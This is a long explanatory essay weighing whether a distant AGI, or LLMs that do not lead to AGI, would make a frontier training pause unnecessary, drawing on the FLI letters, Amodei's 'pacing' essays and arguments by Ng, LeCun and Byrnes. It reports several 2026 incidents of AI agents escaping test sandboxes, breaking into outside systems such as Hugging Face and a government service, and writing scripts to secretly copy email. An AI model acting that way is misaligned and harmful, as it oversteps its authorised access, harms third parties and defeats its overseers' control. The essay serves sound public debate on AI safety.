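# Would distant AGI, or language models that do not bring it closer, make a training pause unnecessary?

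## What is a training pause, and what does the case for it assume?

A training pause is a fixed or open-ended halt to training artificial intelligence models above some level of size or capability. Models already built stay in use. The pause would apply to frontier models, the most capable general AI models at a given time. A small number of companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, made the idea a public cause in March 2023. The idea returned in a milder form in 2026, when senior people at those companies began asking for a way to slow down.

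Most of these proposals stem from worry about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual work. There is no agreed test for AGI, and forecasters use different ones. Some opponents of a pause answer that AGI is far off, and others that the systems now in training do not bring it closer, whenever it comes.

### What a pause stops and what it leaves running

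Nearly all frontier models are large language models (LLMs), neural networks trained mainly to predict text. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the network processes an enormous body of text and, at each point, assigns a probability to every fragment of a word that might come next. A procedure then adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, to make the fragment that actually follows slightly more likely. A frontier run repeats this for weeks or months on many thousands of specialised chips. Developers then usually train the model further by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks such as repairing a program, an automatic check grades the attempts, and the procedure shifts the weights towards whatever earned good grades. Finally, they connect the model to tools such as a web browser. The weights normally stay fixed while customers use the model.

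Developers can improve their models by scaling, which means using more computing power and data in training, or by finding better methods. Improvement from better methods is called algorithmic progress. A pause mainly limits scaling. According to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), most researchers considered the total computation in a training run a good proxy for the resulting model's power, so a pause could apply to every run above some threshold. AI research in general would continue, as would the use of systems already on the market.

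Such a rule would still allow researchers to try new methods on small models and companies to build data centres. Suppose that during the pause someone finds a method that achieves the same ability with half the computation. A run just under the threshold would then produce a model as capable as one that previously took twice as much computation, and developers could use the method in their next large run when the pause ends. A six-month pause in large training runs might therefore delay AGI by less than six months.

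### From "pause" to "pacing"

The institute published its letter on 22 March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, then its strongest model. In it, the institute called on all labs to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and include all key actors, and governments should impose it if the labs could not arrange it quickly. During the pause, labs and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, subject to outside audit, while policymakers worked on new regulators, the tracking of large pools of computing power, liability rules and public money for safety research. In its FAQs, the institute admitted that this work would take longer than six months and said the pause was supposed to gather the political will for it. The letter's page shows 31,810 signatures. Two and a half years later, The Decoder's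 *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* said the letter had had no effect on the pace of the industry.

By then the institute had changed its target to superintelligence, meaning AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) dates the new initiative to 22 October 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing such AI until there is broad scientific consensus that the work "will be done safely and controllably", and strong public support. Unlike the 2023 letter, which set a six-month period and used GPT-4 as its threshold, the 2025 statement sets conditions for lifting the ban and no threshold for a training run. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed both, said it was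 not "a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a demand for adequate safety measures. The statement could still work as an open-ended training pause if regulators decided that the next frontier run risked producing superintelligence, but its single sentence does not specify who would decide that or how.

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI labs published a short statement, "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures at launch (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*) and more than 1,200 a day later (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Nolan lists Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among the signers. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated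 AI development, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford, a policy analyst who had talked to many of the signers, told Nolan that they did not want a pause and that the companies wanted the option to slow down later, with support from a third party.

That request reflects a problem of competition. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes growing agreement among developers that the pace may soon require a slowdown, which no lab can risk starting alone. The statement also followed an incident, disclosed by OpenAI that month, in which its models broke out of an isolated test environment and into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, one Google employee thought deliberate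 pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but signed because a planned approach would be better than a panicked one. In early September, the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws went further than the employees. In a statement on the New York State Assembly's website (2026), they asked the labs to set up a common pacing framework immediately.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that companies should immediately slow the rate at which they improve their models' capabilities. He was explicit that this does not mean halting training. His September essay proposes three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators access like an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its promises. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, governments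 would seek an agreement that includes authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step, and Singh (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*, reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match that commitment.

Two months later, on 30 November, Amodei announced that his own company, Anthropic, had moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks*, the main purposes are to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, the fit between a system's behaviour and what people intend. The company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January. Amodei said that no security incident prompted the decision. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic had already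 moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security projects and was moving more than 100 others. UA.News reports in *Anthropic delays AI model training by six weeks* that smaller-scale research and development continues.

This is a training pause by the definition above, though a narrow one, because one company is holding back one stage of one model. Amodei calls six weeks substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, which is a reason not to see the pause as purely a sacrifice. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that OpenAI had also paused parts of its frontier development after the Hugging Face breach.

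Amodei uses the word "pause" only for something he rejects. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because he believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely. He instead wants a law that requires risk assessments, testing and outside evaluators, and sets speed limits on AI that improves AI. People who favour a real stop find this evasive. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, asks whether Amodei would want an indefinite pause if every relevant party, including China, joined it, and finds no answer. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, had already compared the September proposal to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 50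 while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop the car.

### The four premises

The people behind these proposals disagree about how hard to brake and who should do it. Their reasoning nevertheless has a common shape, and it is easier to argue with when written out:

1. AGI could be catastrophic.
2. AGI may come before the protections against it are ready.
3. Training ever stronger LLMs is what brings AGI closer.
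4. A pause would buy time, and people would use that time to get the protections ready.

If all four assumptions hold, there is a reason to pause, but it may or may not outweigh the harms of pausing, such as delayed medicines or losing a lead to China.

Premise 1 covers both AI systems that escape human control and people who misuse AI. The organisers of the 2025 statement cite risks as severe as human extinction, and Amodei names loss of control, cyberattacks and bioterrorism.

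Premise 2 compares when AGI will arrive with when good enough protections will be in place, including reliable alignment methods, ways of monitoring what a system does, and laws with someone to enforce them. AGI in thirty years would still come too early if the protections took forty. Pause advocates tend to think AGI is near. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, the institute's press release on the 2025 statement, cites leading experts who believe superintelligence is less than ten years away. The institute was more careful in its 2023 FAQs, where it assumed that AGI would come sooner than many expected but acknowledged that this might be wrong. Others stress how far off the protections are. OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, whom Axios quotes, believes that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to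 keep scaling responsibly at full speed "for much longer". In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei writes that in four years models went from barely managing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies, while political institutions move far more slowly. Because the premise says "may", it requires only a serious chance that AGI comes first.

The early documents offer the least argument for premise 3. The signers of the 2023 letter largely took for granted that ever-larger models like GPT-4 were the dangerous line of development. The premise can be true in two ways. LLMs might themselves grow into AGI, or they might only speed up the research that leads to it, by writing code and running experiments for the people or programs that build the next systems.

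The pause camp of 2023 and the pacing camp of 2026 disagree on premise 4. Amodei thinks the early calls made little sense because nobody had a good answer for what to do with the extra time. The models of those days could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, and he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Today's models do misbehave in ways worth studying, and he believes that spending even an extra year or two on alignment before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. This is a real concession to the critics of the first letter. It makes the value of a pause depend on when it happens, because a pause that comes too early leaves researchers with little to work on.

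### Where the two beliefs cut in

Someone who believes AGI is far off denies premise 2. They think the protections will be ready in time at the ordinary pace of research and lawmaking, so nobody needs to stop training to wait for them.

Someone who believes that LLMs do not speed progress towards AGI denies premise 3. If they are right, AGI will arrive on the same date whether or not the labs keep training LLMs. A pause would then add no time before AGI, so premise 4 is also false.

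Denying either that AGI is near or that LLMs bring it closer is enough to break the argument, and a person can deny one without denying the other. An LLM sceptic, someone who thinks that LLMs will not become AGI however much developers improve them, may still expect AGI soon by another route. That person has good reason to worry about AGI and only doubts that a training pause would help. Someone else may expect LLMs to develop into AGI, but slowly. Both views appeared almost from the start of the debate. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and Andrew Ng, a prominent AI educator, argued against the letter in an online discussion that VentureBeat covered in April 2023.

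Refuting this argument would not remove every reason for a pause. In its FAQs, the institute answers readers who think AGI is hype by pointing to misuse of systems that nobody would call AGI, such as a drug-design model that researchers used in 2022 to generate novel biochemical weapons.

Amodei's September essay relies on both of the disputed premises. He writes that AI has been advancing drastically faster "since roughly this summer", mainly because AI is getting better at building the next generation of AI. This is called recursive self-improvement, and it is "full" when no human takes part. If he is right, premise 3 holds even if no LLM ever becomes AGI, because today's LLMs are helping to research and build whatever comes next. His claim also supports premise 2, since faster progress would bring AGI sooner and leave less time for safety work and legislation. The danger he considers most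 immediate does not require AGI. He thinks a swarm of agents as badly aligned as the ones that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months by turning hijacked computers into a lasting network.

He runs one of the companies in the race, and his dates are guesses. The claim of faster progress has some outside support. METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff at the company's invitation. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that AI itself accounted for much of the gain. But that estimate covers well-specified tasks, and a good part of the work toward AGI may consist of problems that nobody yet knows how to specify.

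## Why would a distant AGI make a pause unnecessary?

In April 2023, a few weeks after the Future of Life Institute published its letter, Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun explained in an online conversation why they opposed a six-month pause. Ng thought that competing labs would not slow down voluntarily and that a government ban would be terrible innovation policy. But much of their case rested on their belief that AGI was far away. Ng pictured another 30 or 50 years of exciting progress, after which there might be "some sort of AGI". He said it was hard to see how a short stop at the beginning of a 50-year journey would help.

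LeCun was less specific about the date, but he had no doubt that machines would equal or surpass people in every domain at some point in the next few decades. He considered it premature, however, to discuss how to make such a system safe until somebody had a blueprint for one with at least a chance of reaching human intelligence. He said nobody can design seat belts for a car that does not exist, or safe jet engines before inventing the airplane.

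A week later, Ng (2023) argued in *Time to Push Back on AI Pessimism* that a pause would slow valuable innovations and do little good, because six months were unlikely to matter much in a "decades-long journey toward AGI".

These remarks combine three logically independent claims: extra time is less useful when plenty remains, very early safety work is poorly targeted, and delay has immediate drawbacks.

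### Six months out of fifty years

A half-year pause would add one percent to fifty years of preparation, or a sixth to three years. That difference matters only if earlier years of preparation achieve more than later ones. This is plausible for research, since people tend to solve the easiest of the important problems first.

One way to put numbers on the idea is to let the value of preparation grow with the logarithm of the time available, ln T, where T is the number of years left before AGI. On this curve every doubling of the time is worth the same, so going from two years to four helps as much as going from 25 to 50. If a pause of length d delays AGI by its full length, it adds

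ln(T + d) − ln(T) = ln((T + d) / T).

With AGI three years away, a six-month pause adds ln(3.5/3), or 0.154. With AGI fifty years away it adds ln(50.5/50), or 0.010, which is about 15 times less. The units have no meaning of their own and only the ratio matters. The model is purely illustrative, because nobody has measured how the returns to AI safety work diminish, and the result depends heavily on the curve:

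| How preparation pays off | Value of six months, AGI in 3 years | Value of six months, AGI in 50 years | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithm of the time | 0.154 | 0.010 | about 15 |
| Square root of the time | 0.139 | 0.035 | about 4 |
| Every year worth the same | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

If every year of preparation is worth the same, the distance to AGI does not by itself change the value of a pause. Ng's argument therefore depends on fairly strong diminishing returns to preparation, an assumption he did not defend.

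Preparation might also be of little use until it is finished. Suppose an international inspection system takes 20 years to build and is nearly useless until it is complete. A six-month pause would then add nothing if AGI is three or fifty years away, but a great deal if AGI would otherwise arrive a few months before the system is ready. The value of a pause would depend on the gap that premise 2 describes, not on the distance to AGI.

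Even on the logarithmic curve, someone could answer that if AGI is distant, the pause should be longer. To be worth as much as a six-month pause that starts three years before AGI, one that starts fifty years before would also have to lengthen the remaining time by a sixth, or more than eight years. A pause that long carries a risk that a six-month one largely avoids, because chips would keep improving. Nora Belrose, an AI researcher who argued against a pause in 2023, pointed out that most proposals don't restrict the development of new chips. Between 2006 and 2021, the performance per dollar of graphics chips, the kind used to train AI models, doubled every 2.5 years. At that rate it improves by about 15 percent in six months and roughly tenfold in eight years and four months. If governments then lifted the pause all at once, developers could immediately train much larger models, and capabilities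 might jump. Belrose considers sudden jumps the main source of catastrophic risk, because they leave people little time to notice and correct a system's faults. Someone who expects AGI in fifty years thus has a reason to reject a short pause as useless and a long one as risky.

The reasoning so far treats fifty years as a known date, but people who say that AGI is fifty years away usually mean that fifty years is their median estimate. They put half of the probability on earlier dates, some of which may be quite near. Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who doubts that LLMs will become AGI, made this point in 2023 to others who share his doubt. He argued that the field had looked wildly different 10 or 20 years earlier, and that another 10 or 20 years would be enough to invent a new technique, refine it and scale it up. He therefore thought that doubts about LLMs could justify confidence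 that AGI would not arrive in the next year or so, but not the same confidence about the next two decades.

A small chance of early AGI can account for most of a pause's value. Suppose someone gives AGI a 10 percent chance of arriving in three years and a 90 percent chance of arriving in fifty. On the logarithmic curve, a six-month pause is worth 0.1 × 0.154 + 0.9 × 0.010, or about 0.024. That is roughly two and a half times its value to someone who is certain of fifty years, and nearly two-thirds of it comes from the 10 percent chance. A median of fifty years is therefore a weak reason to dismiss a pause, and Ng would need to show the stronger claim that early dates are very unlikely.

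### Seat belts before the car

LeCun's analogy implies that people can't know which safety features AGI will need until they know what it will be made of. He expected later systems to have a different design from GPT-4 and to be much easier to control, though people would still have to give them good objectives. In his account, people make a technology safe as they develop it. The first cars, for example, had poor brakes and no seat belts, and there were no traffic signals. People improved the brakes and added the rest as they learned what went wrong, and regulators eventually began to check the results.

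Another AI researcher went further in an essay explaining why they would not campaign for a pause. The researcher argued that if everyone stopped building models and worked only on alignment, the work would turn into philosophy. It would require a theory general enough to cover every conceivable kind of AI, which the researcher thought impossible. For example, someone working on alignment in the 1990s would not have focused on LLMs.

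Belrose used history to support a similar conclusion. Engineers rarely get a complex system right on the first try, so they build it, find its faults and correct them. She argued that a pause breaks this loop by confining researchers to models no stronger than GPT-4, which she thought people could already align pretty well. She compared a pause to the years before OpenAI released GPT-3, a weaker predecessor of GPT-4, in 2020. During those years, alignment researchers had nothing resembling a general intelligence to experiment on. They wrote theory and ran toy experiments, which she thought did very little to help anyone align powerful AI and may have spread misleading ideas.

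During a pause, researchers would keep every model already built, which makes the comparison weaker than it looks. In 2023 this meant GPT-4, and the objection had some force, as Amodei conceded in his remark about learning human psychology from bacteria. By late 2026 the models included agents, systems that carry out long tasks with tools, and these sometimes behaved in ways that their makers could not explain but that researchers could investigate during a pause. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* describes a case that OpenAI disclosed on 18 November. An agent wrote scripts that would have secretly copied outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, though it never ran them. OpenAI suspected that the behaviour came from training its models to resist malicious instructions hidden in the material they read, but said it was uncertain.

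The seat-belt argument is also in tension with the argument that researchers need stronger models. If AGI will be so different from today's systems that nobody can yet design for it, then training a larger LLM does not give safety researchers the system they need to study either. The essay's author predicted that any AI capable of killing everyone would be nothing like current models, but also recommended building current models to understand the dangerous ones. Belrose largely avoids this problem because she expects lessons from today's neural networks to carry over to later ones. But her argument does not depend on AGI being distant. If she is right, a pause three years before AGI would also harm alignment research.

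LeCun's analogy works best when a long time passes between the blueprint and the machine. Cars spread over decades, and a badly designed one could kill only a few people at a time. Nuclear energy developed faster. Chemists in Berlin discovered uranium fission in December 1938, and physicists in Chicago had a self-sustaining reactor running by December 1942. If AGI followed its blueprint as quickly, people would have four years to do safety work based on the actual design.

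LeCun told an audience in Seoul in October 2026 that AI evolves gradually and in many fields, so a superhuman system cannot suddenly appear and rule humanity (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). He added that developing AI under proper safety standards is safer than building jets. In 2023 he had used the jet engine to argue that it was too early to design for safety. The two statements are compatible if he meant standards for the systems of 2026, but then there is plenty of safety work to do before anyone has a blueprint for AGI.

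Seat belts are also a poor comparison for much of what pause advocates want to prepare, because a register of large data centres, trained inspectors, and a treaty that lets countries check each other's compliance depend much less on the design of the system. These take years to set up, but Lee Kwang-hyung, a former president of the South Korean research university KAIST, thinks governments will manage it when they need to. He told 유 (2026), in *AI 속도조절, 기득권 유지 의도 혼재… 터미네이터 세상 안 온다*, that if AI comes to threaten humanity as nuclear weapons do, countries will cooperate and create something like the International Atomic Energy Agency.

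The International Atomic Energy Agency was founded in 1957, twelve years after the bombing of Hiroshima, and by then three countries had nuclear weapons. If governments waited for an equally clear demonstration of AI's dangers and then took twelve years to respond, their inspectors would be useful only if AI changed slowly in the meantime.

Institutions are slow to build, which is a stronger reason to start early than to stop training. If AGI were fifty years away, governments could spend twelve or even thirty years building an inspectorate while labs kept training models. Slow institutions support the case for a pause only if they would not be ready before AGI arrives, or if governments will not start building them without a pause. The Future of Life Institute relied partly on the second possibility when it said its pause was meant to gather political will.

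The same distinction applies to alignment research. Byrnes wrote that people should be working frantically on alignment even if they knew AGI was many decades away. He may well be right, because in some research each result depends on the one before it, so a hundred researchers with one year cannot replace ten researchers with ten years. But a society can hire alignment researchers today without pausing training. Byrnes himself doubted that a pause in training very large models would help, since he expects AGI to come from a different kind of system.

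### What waiting costs

Ng thought a pause would delay benefits in education, health care and coaching, where he saw people using AI and expected a model better than GPT-4 to help. He preferred to put more effort into safety research while development continued. LeCun compared stopping AI to the Ottoman Empire's suppression of the printing press, which he blamed for turning a region once dominant in mathematics and science into an intellectual backwater. Printing in the empire's main languages was delayed by more than two centuries, so the comparison fits an open-ended ban better than a six-month pause.

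A training pause deprives people of what they could have done with the next models but can't do with existing ones. They lose this whether AGI is three years away or fifty. On the logarithmic curve, the safety benefit of a pause is 15 times smaller at fifty years than at three. The two claims together make a stronger case than either does alone, because as AGI gets more distant, a smaller benefit has to outweigh the same loss.

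The argument from proportions also works against Ng. If six months out of fifty years is too little to matter for safety, it is an equally small share of the time for progress in medicine and education. Ng needs to explain why six months matters much more for those benefits than for safety. He could answer that preparation may have diminishing returns, while a patient who dies during those six months gains nothing from a drug that arrives later. But that answer depends on whether preparation has diminishing returns, and a slightly lower chance of a large enough catastrophe could still outweigh the lost benefits.

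A government-imposed training pause that comes decades before the danger could also make politicians unwilling to act when the danger is close, because voters may remember a false alarm. Some people who take the risk from AI very seriously share this worry, though they think it unfair to blame anyone for preparing on reasonable evidence. Much would depend on how people used the time, since a pause that produced useful safety research would be harder to dismiss as a panic.

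### Harm before AGI

A pause could still be justified if less capable systems can do serious damage, even if AGI is fifty years away, preparation has steeply diminishing returns, and early safety work on AGI is wasted. Ng and LeCun acknowledged that AI could cause harm before AGI, mentioning bias, toxic output and the concentration of power, and LeCun supported regulating products. But Ng saw no realistic risk of AI escaping human control. He said this would require an AGI that could outsmart billions of people who did not want it to harm them, which he thought implausible for decades and perhaps for centuries.

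In 2026, systems that fall short of AGI escaped from their test environments. The best-known case is OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face in July, and Mint's *From OpenAI to Meta Muse, AI agents are making decisions without humans* lists others. In September, OpenAI disclosed that an internal model had entered non-public parts of an Australian government service while looking for public statistics, but the company found no evidence that it had accessed personal information. Anthropic reported in July that three of its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests, and a review in September found a fourth case from January. By May, METR's database contained 44 incidents in which agents had clearly acted against their users' intent.

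Marcus (2026), in *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands*, cites a much larger count that is harder to interpret: an Axios report of tens of thousands of security incidents at OpenAI and other companies. Most have caused no known real-world harm. None of the cases that Mint describes came close to a catastrophe, and none shows an AI defeating a determined effort to shut it down. But the Mint cases do show that an AI can leave the environment where its developers put it and break into somebody else's computers without matching people across all intellectual work. Ng's assumption that escape would require AGI was wrong in at least that limited sense.

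The incidents did not alarm LeCun, who told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that they came from poor human oversight and system design and were "totally preventable". In his view, the agents did exactly what people had asked them to do, and the isolated environments meant to contain them were leaky. Stuart Russell disagreed. Hindustan Times reports that he called the incidents "significant loss of control events" and stressed that the agents had also taken over a large part of OpenAI's own computing infrastructure.

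OpenAI's account partly supports both men. The company said it had not intended its models' actions, which resulted from their attempts to solve tests it had given them. People had set the goal, as LeCun says, but the agents found their own way to pursue it, by entering systems without authorisation. LeCun is probably right that better isolation would have stopped many of these incidents, but two of the leading AI companies failed to provide it in several cases. If companies can build agents that break into other people's systems before they can reliably contain those agents, protections already lag behind capabilities, decades before Ng's date for AGI.

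This still does not justify a training pause, because the agents in these incidents already exist and a pause would leave them in use. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent LLM sceptic, proposes a remedy that fits the problem more closely. In *We must recall open-ended AI agents with internet access from the market* (2026), he wants companies to withdraw such agents until they can fix them, as a carmaker would recall cars with defective brakes. LeCun suggested a similar rule in 2023, when an audience member asked what would make a pause a good idea. He answered that if a small trial of a product revealed real harm, its maker should stop deploying it, without any ban on research. He and Marcus now disagree about whether the agents of 2026 are bad enough to justify withdrawing them.

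The incidents support a pause in training only if the next models are likely to do the same things more skilfully before the labs learn to contain them. Amodei believes this, and a person can agree with him while expecting AGI in fifty years, because breaking into computers requires far less ability than matching people at everything. LeCun's doubts about LLMs do little to remove this worry. *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (Nam, 2026) reports that LeCun considers these models limited because they do not reliably understand physical laws or predict the consequences of actions. An agent needs little understanding of physics to break into a server, and it is more dangerous there if it cannot predict the consequences of what it does.

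## Why would a pause be unnecessary if language models do not bring AGI closer?

LLM sceptics who expect AGI soon object to a training pause for a different reason. If AGI will come from some other kind of program, halting LLM training may delay it no more than halting work on chess engines would.

### Three claims about language models

People who say that LLMs do not bring AGI closer may mean any of three things:

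1. LLMs will not themselves become AGI.
2. LLMs do not help researchers find whatever will.
3. LLMs draw money and talent away from whatever will.

As a way of delaying AGI, a pause is pointless only if LLMs neither become AGI nor speed up the search for it. Showing that LLMs cannot become AGI is not enough, because they might still help researchers find it, just as good microscopes help biologists find vaccines sooner.

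If LLMs also draw money and talent away from the right approach to AGI, a pause on LLMs would make AGI arrive sooner, because some of that money and talent would move to that approach. Nearly everyone who asks for a pause wants AGI later, so the pause would work against their goal. Someone who wants AGI sooner could support a pause on LLMs because it would speed up AGI.

This third claim matters only if LLMs are not the route to AGI, because otherwise the money is already funding the right approach. The claim could hold even if LLMs are useful to researchers, since the LLM industry can draw people away from a promising approach while giving better tools to those who stay. The effect of a pause on progress toward AGI would then depend on which influence is larger.

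### How the verdict depends on the design of AGI

Steven Byrnes, the LLM sceptic discussed above who does not trust predictions that AGI is distant, took up this question a month after the Future of Life Institute's letter. In *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*, Byrnes (2023) considered what would follow if LLMs fell short of AGI, without trying to show that they will. He wrote about "transformative AI", meaning AI that would radically change the world, but reading "AGI" instead makes little difference to this argument.

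Byrnes was annoyed that people treated doubts about LLMs as a refutation of the risk from AI. One of his examples is the blogger Sarah Constantin's essay "Why I am not an AI doomer". Constantin accepts that AGI is possible, that by default it kills everyone, and that making it value human life is difficult and may be impossible. She disagrees only with the claim that this will happen soon and through larger LLMs. Another example is an essay by Venkatesh Rao, which concludes that a language model trained on internet text won't become a powerful agent, though an AI with a robot body might. Byrnes replied that people would then sooner or later build the AI with the robot body, and the discussion should be about whether that one is dangerous.

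Byrnes divided possible future systems into six categories, labelled A to F. *Summaries of top forum posts (24th − 30th April 2023)* (2023), a digest from the week he published, boils them down to three possibilities: an LLM, something similar to LLMs or involving them, and a quite different algorithm. His verdict on a pause in training unprecedentedly large models changes from one to the next:

| Category | Kind of system | Chance Byrnes gave it | His verdict on a pause |
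|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | LLMs | pretty low | probably good |
| C | similar to LLMs, or involving them | pretty low, with less confidence | maybe good |
| D, E and F | quite different algorithms | most of the probability, E above all | probably counterproductive |

The boundary between D and E seems to separate deep neural networks, the many-layered kind that nearly all current AI uses, from networks built more like a brain. Byrnes thought E was the most likely, and believed he might be the only full-time researcher on catastrophic AI risk who thought so. He also said the difference hardly matters for safety.

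Byrnes's verdicts follow from what he thinks currently holds AGI back. If AGI will be an LLM, developers mostly need scale, and a pause deprives them of it. If it will be something quite different, nobody can scale it up yet because nobody has invented it. Its arrival date then depends on algorithmic progress, which a training pause does not restrict. Byrnes also suggested that scaling and algorithmic progress currently compete with each other, so limiting scaling would speed up algorithmic progress. He called this a guess and offered no data for it.

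He also suspected that the final step would need little computing power. He thought a system the size of GPT-4, or a much smaller one, would be plenty for transformative AI given better algorithms, because he estimated that a human brain performs fewer calculations per second than one good graphics chip. If that is right, a pause with GPT-4 as its threshold, like the one in the 2023 letter, would not forbid the training run that produces AGI.

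This last point is uncertain, because the amount of computation a brain does per second is weak evidence of how much people will need to create something equivalent the first time. The inventors of a new approach may need very large runs before it works well. A rule based on the amount of computation would stop those runs whatever the model's design, if the pause is still in force by then. The claim that a pause misses non-LLM systems is therefore strongest if those systems turn out to need little computation to train.

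A reader of Byrnes's post added that "LLM" is too coarse a term here. A sceptic might believe that today's design will fail however large it gets, that the same kind of network would succeed if trained on something other than predicting text, or that a language model could succeed only with a different kind of network or training process. The reader thought that the choice of interventions depends heavily on which of these the sceptic believes. Someone who holds the second view should expect AGI to come from large training runs much like today's, so that view gives them no reason to think a pause useless.

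Byrnes also disliked diverting effort away from LLMs because he expects AGI to rely far more on reinforcement learning than the LLMs of 2023 did, and he thinks that more reinforcement learning generally makes a system less safe. He would be slightly less worried about AI if he believed that plain LLMs were enough to reach AGI. In his view, a pause could both speed up AGI and push researchers towards a more dangerous type. Another reader asked why an unknown algorithm shouldn't turn out to be easy to control. LeCun predicts that the successors of LLMs will be, so he and Byrnes, both LLM sceptics, would draw opposite conclusions about whether diverting effort away from LLMs is dangerous.

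In June 2026 Byrnes added a note saying that he still basically stands by the post but regrets the word "plateau". He compares LLMs to chess engines. Each new version of Stockfish, the leading engine, easily beats the one before it, with no sign of levelling off, yet no chess engine will ever take over the world. He thinks LLMs may or may not keep getting better at some things, but will always be bad at others that transformative AI must be able to do.

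With this correction, LLMs' rising scores since 2023 no longer count against his position unless they measure the missing abilities. But the correction also makes his case against a pause harder to defend. An LLM that stopped improving in 2024 couldn't be much help to anyone in 2030, whereas one that keeps improving at programming and mathematics might be a great help, even if it never acquires the missing abilities.

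### Programming tools or research assistants?

Readers of the 2023 post immediately raised this problem. One pointed out that LLMs help people write code, communicate ideas and do research faster, whether or not they lead to AGI, and that this could bring new algorithms sooner. A pause would then be neutral or good even for someone who shares Byrnes's doubts, because it would keep more powerful models from speeding up the search for new algorithms.

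Byrnes agreed that this was one consideration and listed others on both sides. A pause might slow algorithmic progress because research assistants would be worse, because researchers may need many runs of GPT-4's size to learn what works, and because companies would have less profit to reinvest. It might speed up algorithmic progress if enormous training runs distract researchers from looking for better methods. A pause would also lower the cost of reaching the front of the field, so more companies and a wider variety of researchers could take part. They would compete on methods, since nobody could win by training the largest model. On balance he expected, without great confidence, that a pause would produce more algorithmic progress.

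Much of the disagreement was about how useful the assistants would become. In the discussion of *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*, Byrnes put them in the same category as PyTorch and TensorFlow, which are free software libraries for building neural networks, and Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. Those tools already saved researchers time, and he did not expect LLMs to be "wildly more impactful".

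Byrnes's exchange with a different reader gives some support to this. Judea Pearl published belief propagation, a method for updating probabilities across a network of connected facts, in 1982, and Byrnes asked why nobody had published it in 1962. The reader answered that it would have been hard to test and of little use before computers. Byrnes replied that a 1960s computer could have run it. If good ideas can go undiscovered for twenty years after the tools to use them exist, better tools may not bring the next one much closer. But an LLM that reads the literature and proposes ideas is a different kind of tool from a faster computer, and might have shortened that sort of delay.

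Another commenter accepted that LLMs would level off, but expected them first to help people build something better, which would then help build its successor. The commenter could not see why an automated process that read all published papers and code and tried millions of ideas would fail to find the missing algorithms. That process works only if a computer can distinguish good ideas from bad ones with little computing power. It might miss the start of a new approach, because new approaches often perform worse than mature ones at first.

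In June 2026 Byrnes repeated his comparison of LLMs to PyTorch. He thinks LLMs will always be worse than people at the kind of research that produces a new type of AI. METR's finding that AI accounted for much of a doubling in Anthropic's pace is hard to reconcile with the idea that LLMs are an ordinary programming tool. But Anthropic's researchers were improving LLMs, and Byrnes could reply that he expects LLMs to be good at that work.

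### Did language models set AGI back?

François Chollet, an AI researcher, devised the ARC puzzles to test how well a system copes with problems unlike any it has seen. In June 2024 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that OpenAI had probably set back progress towards AGI by five to ten years. *Is AI about to enter a period of stagnation* (2024) quotes his two reasons.

Chollet's first reason is secrecy. He said that four years earlier, labs had openly shared all their best results, but OpenAI caused all the frontier labs to stop publishing. Researchers elsewhere could no longer build on the newest work. For example, he said the big labs had tried his own puzzles, got bad results and published nothing, so nobody else learned from the failure.

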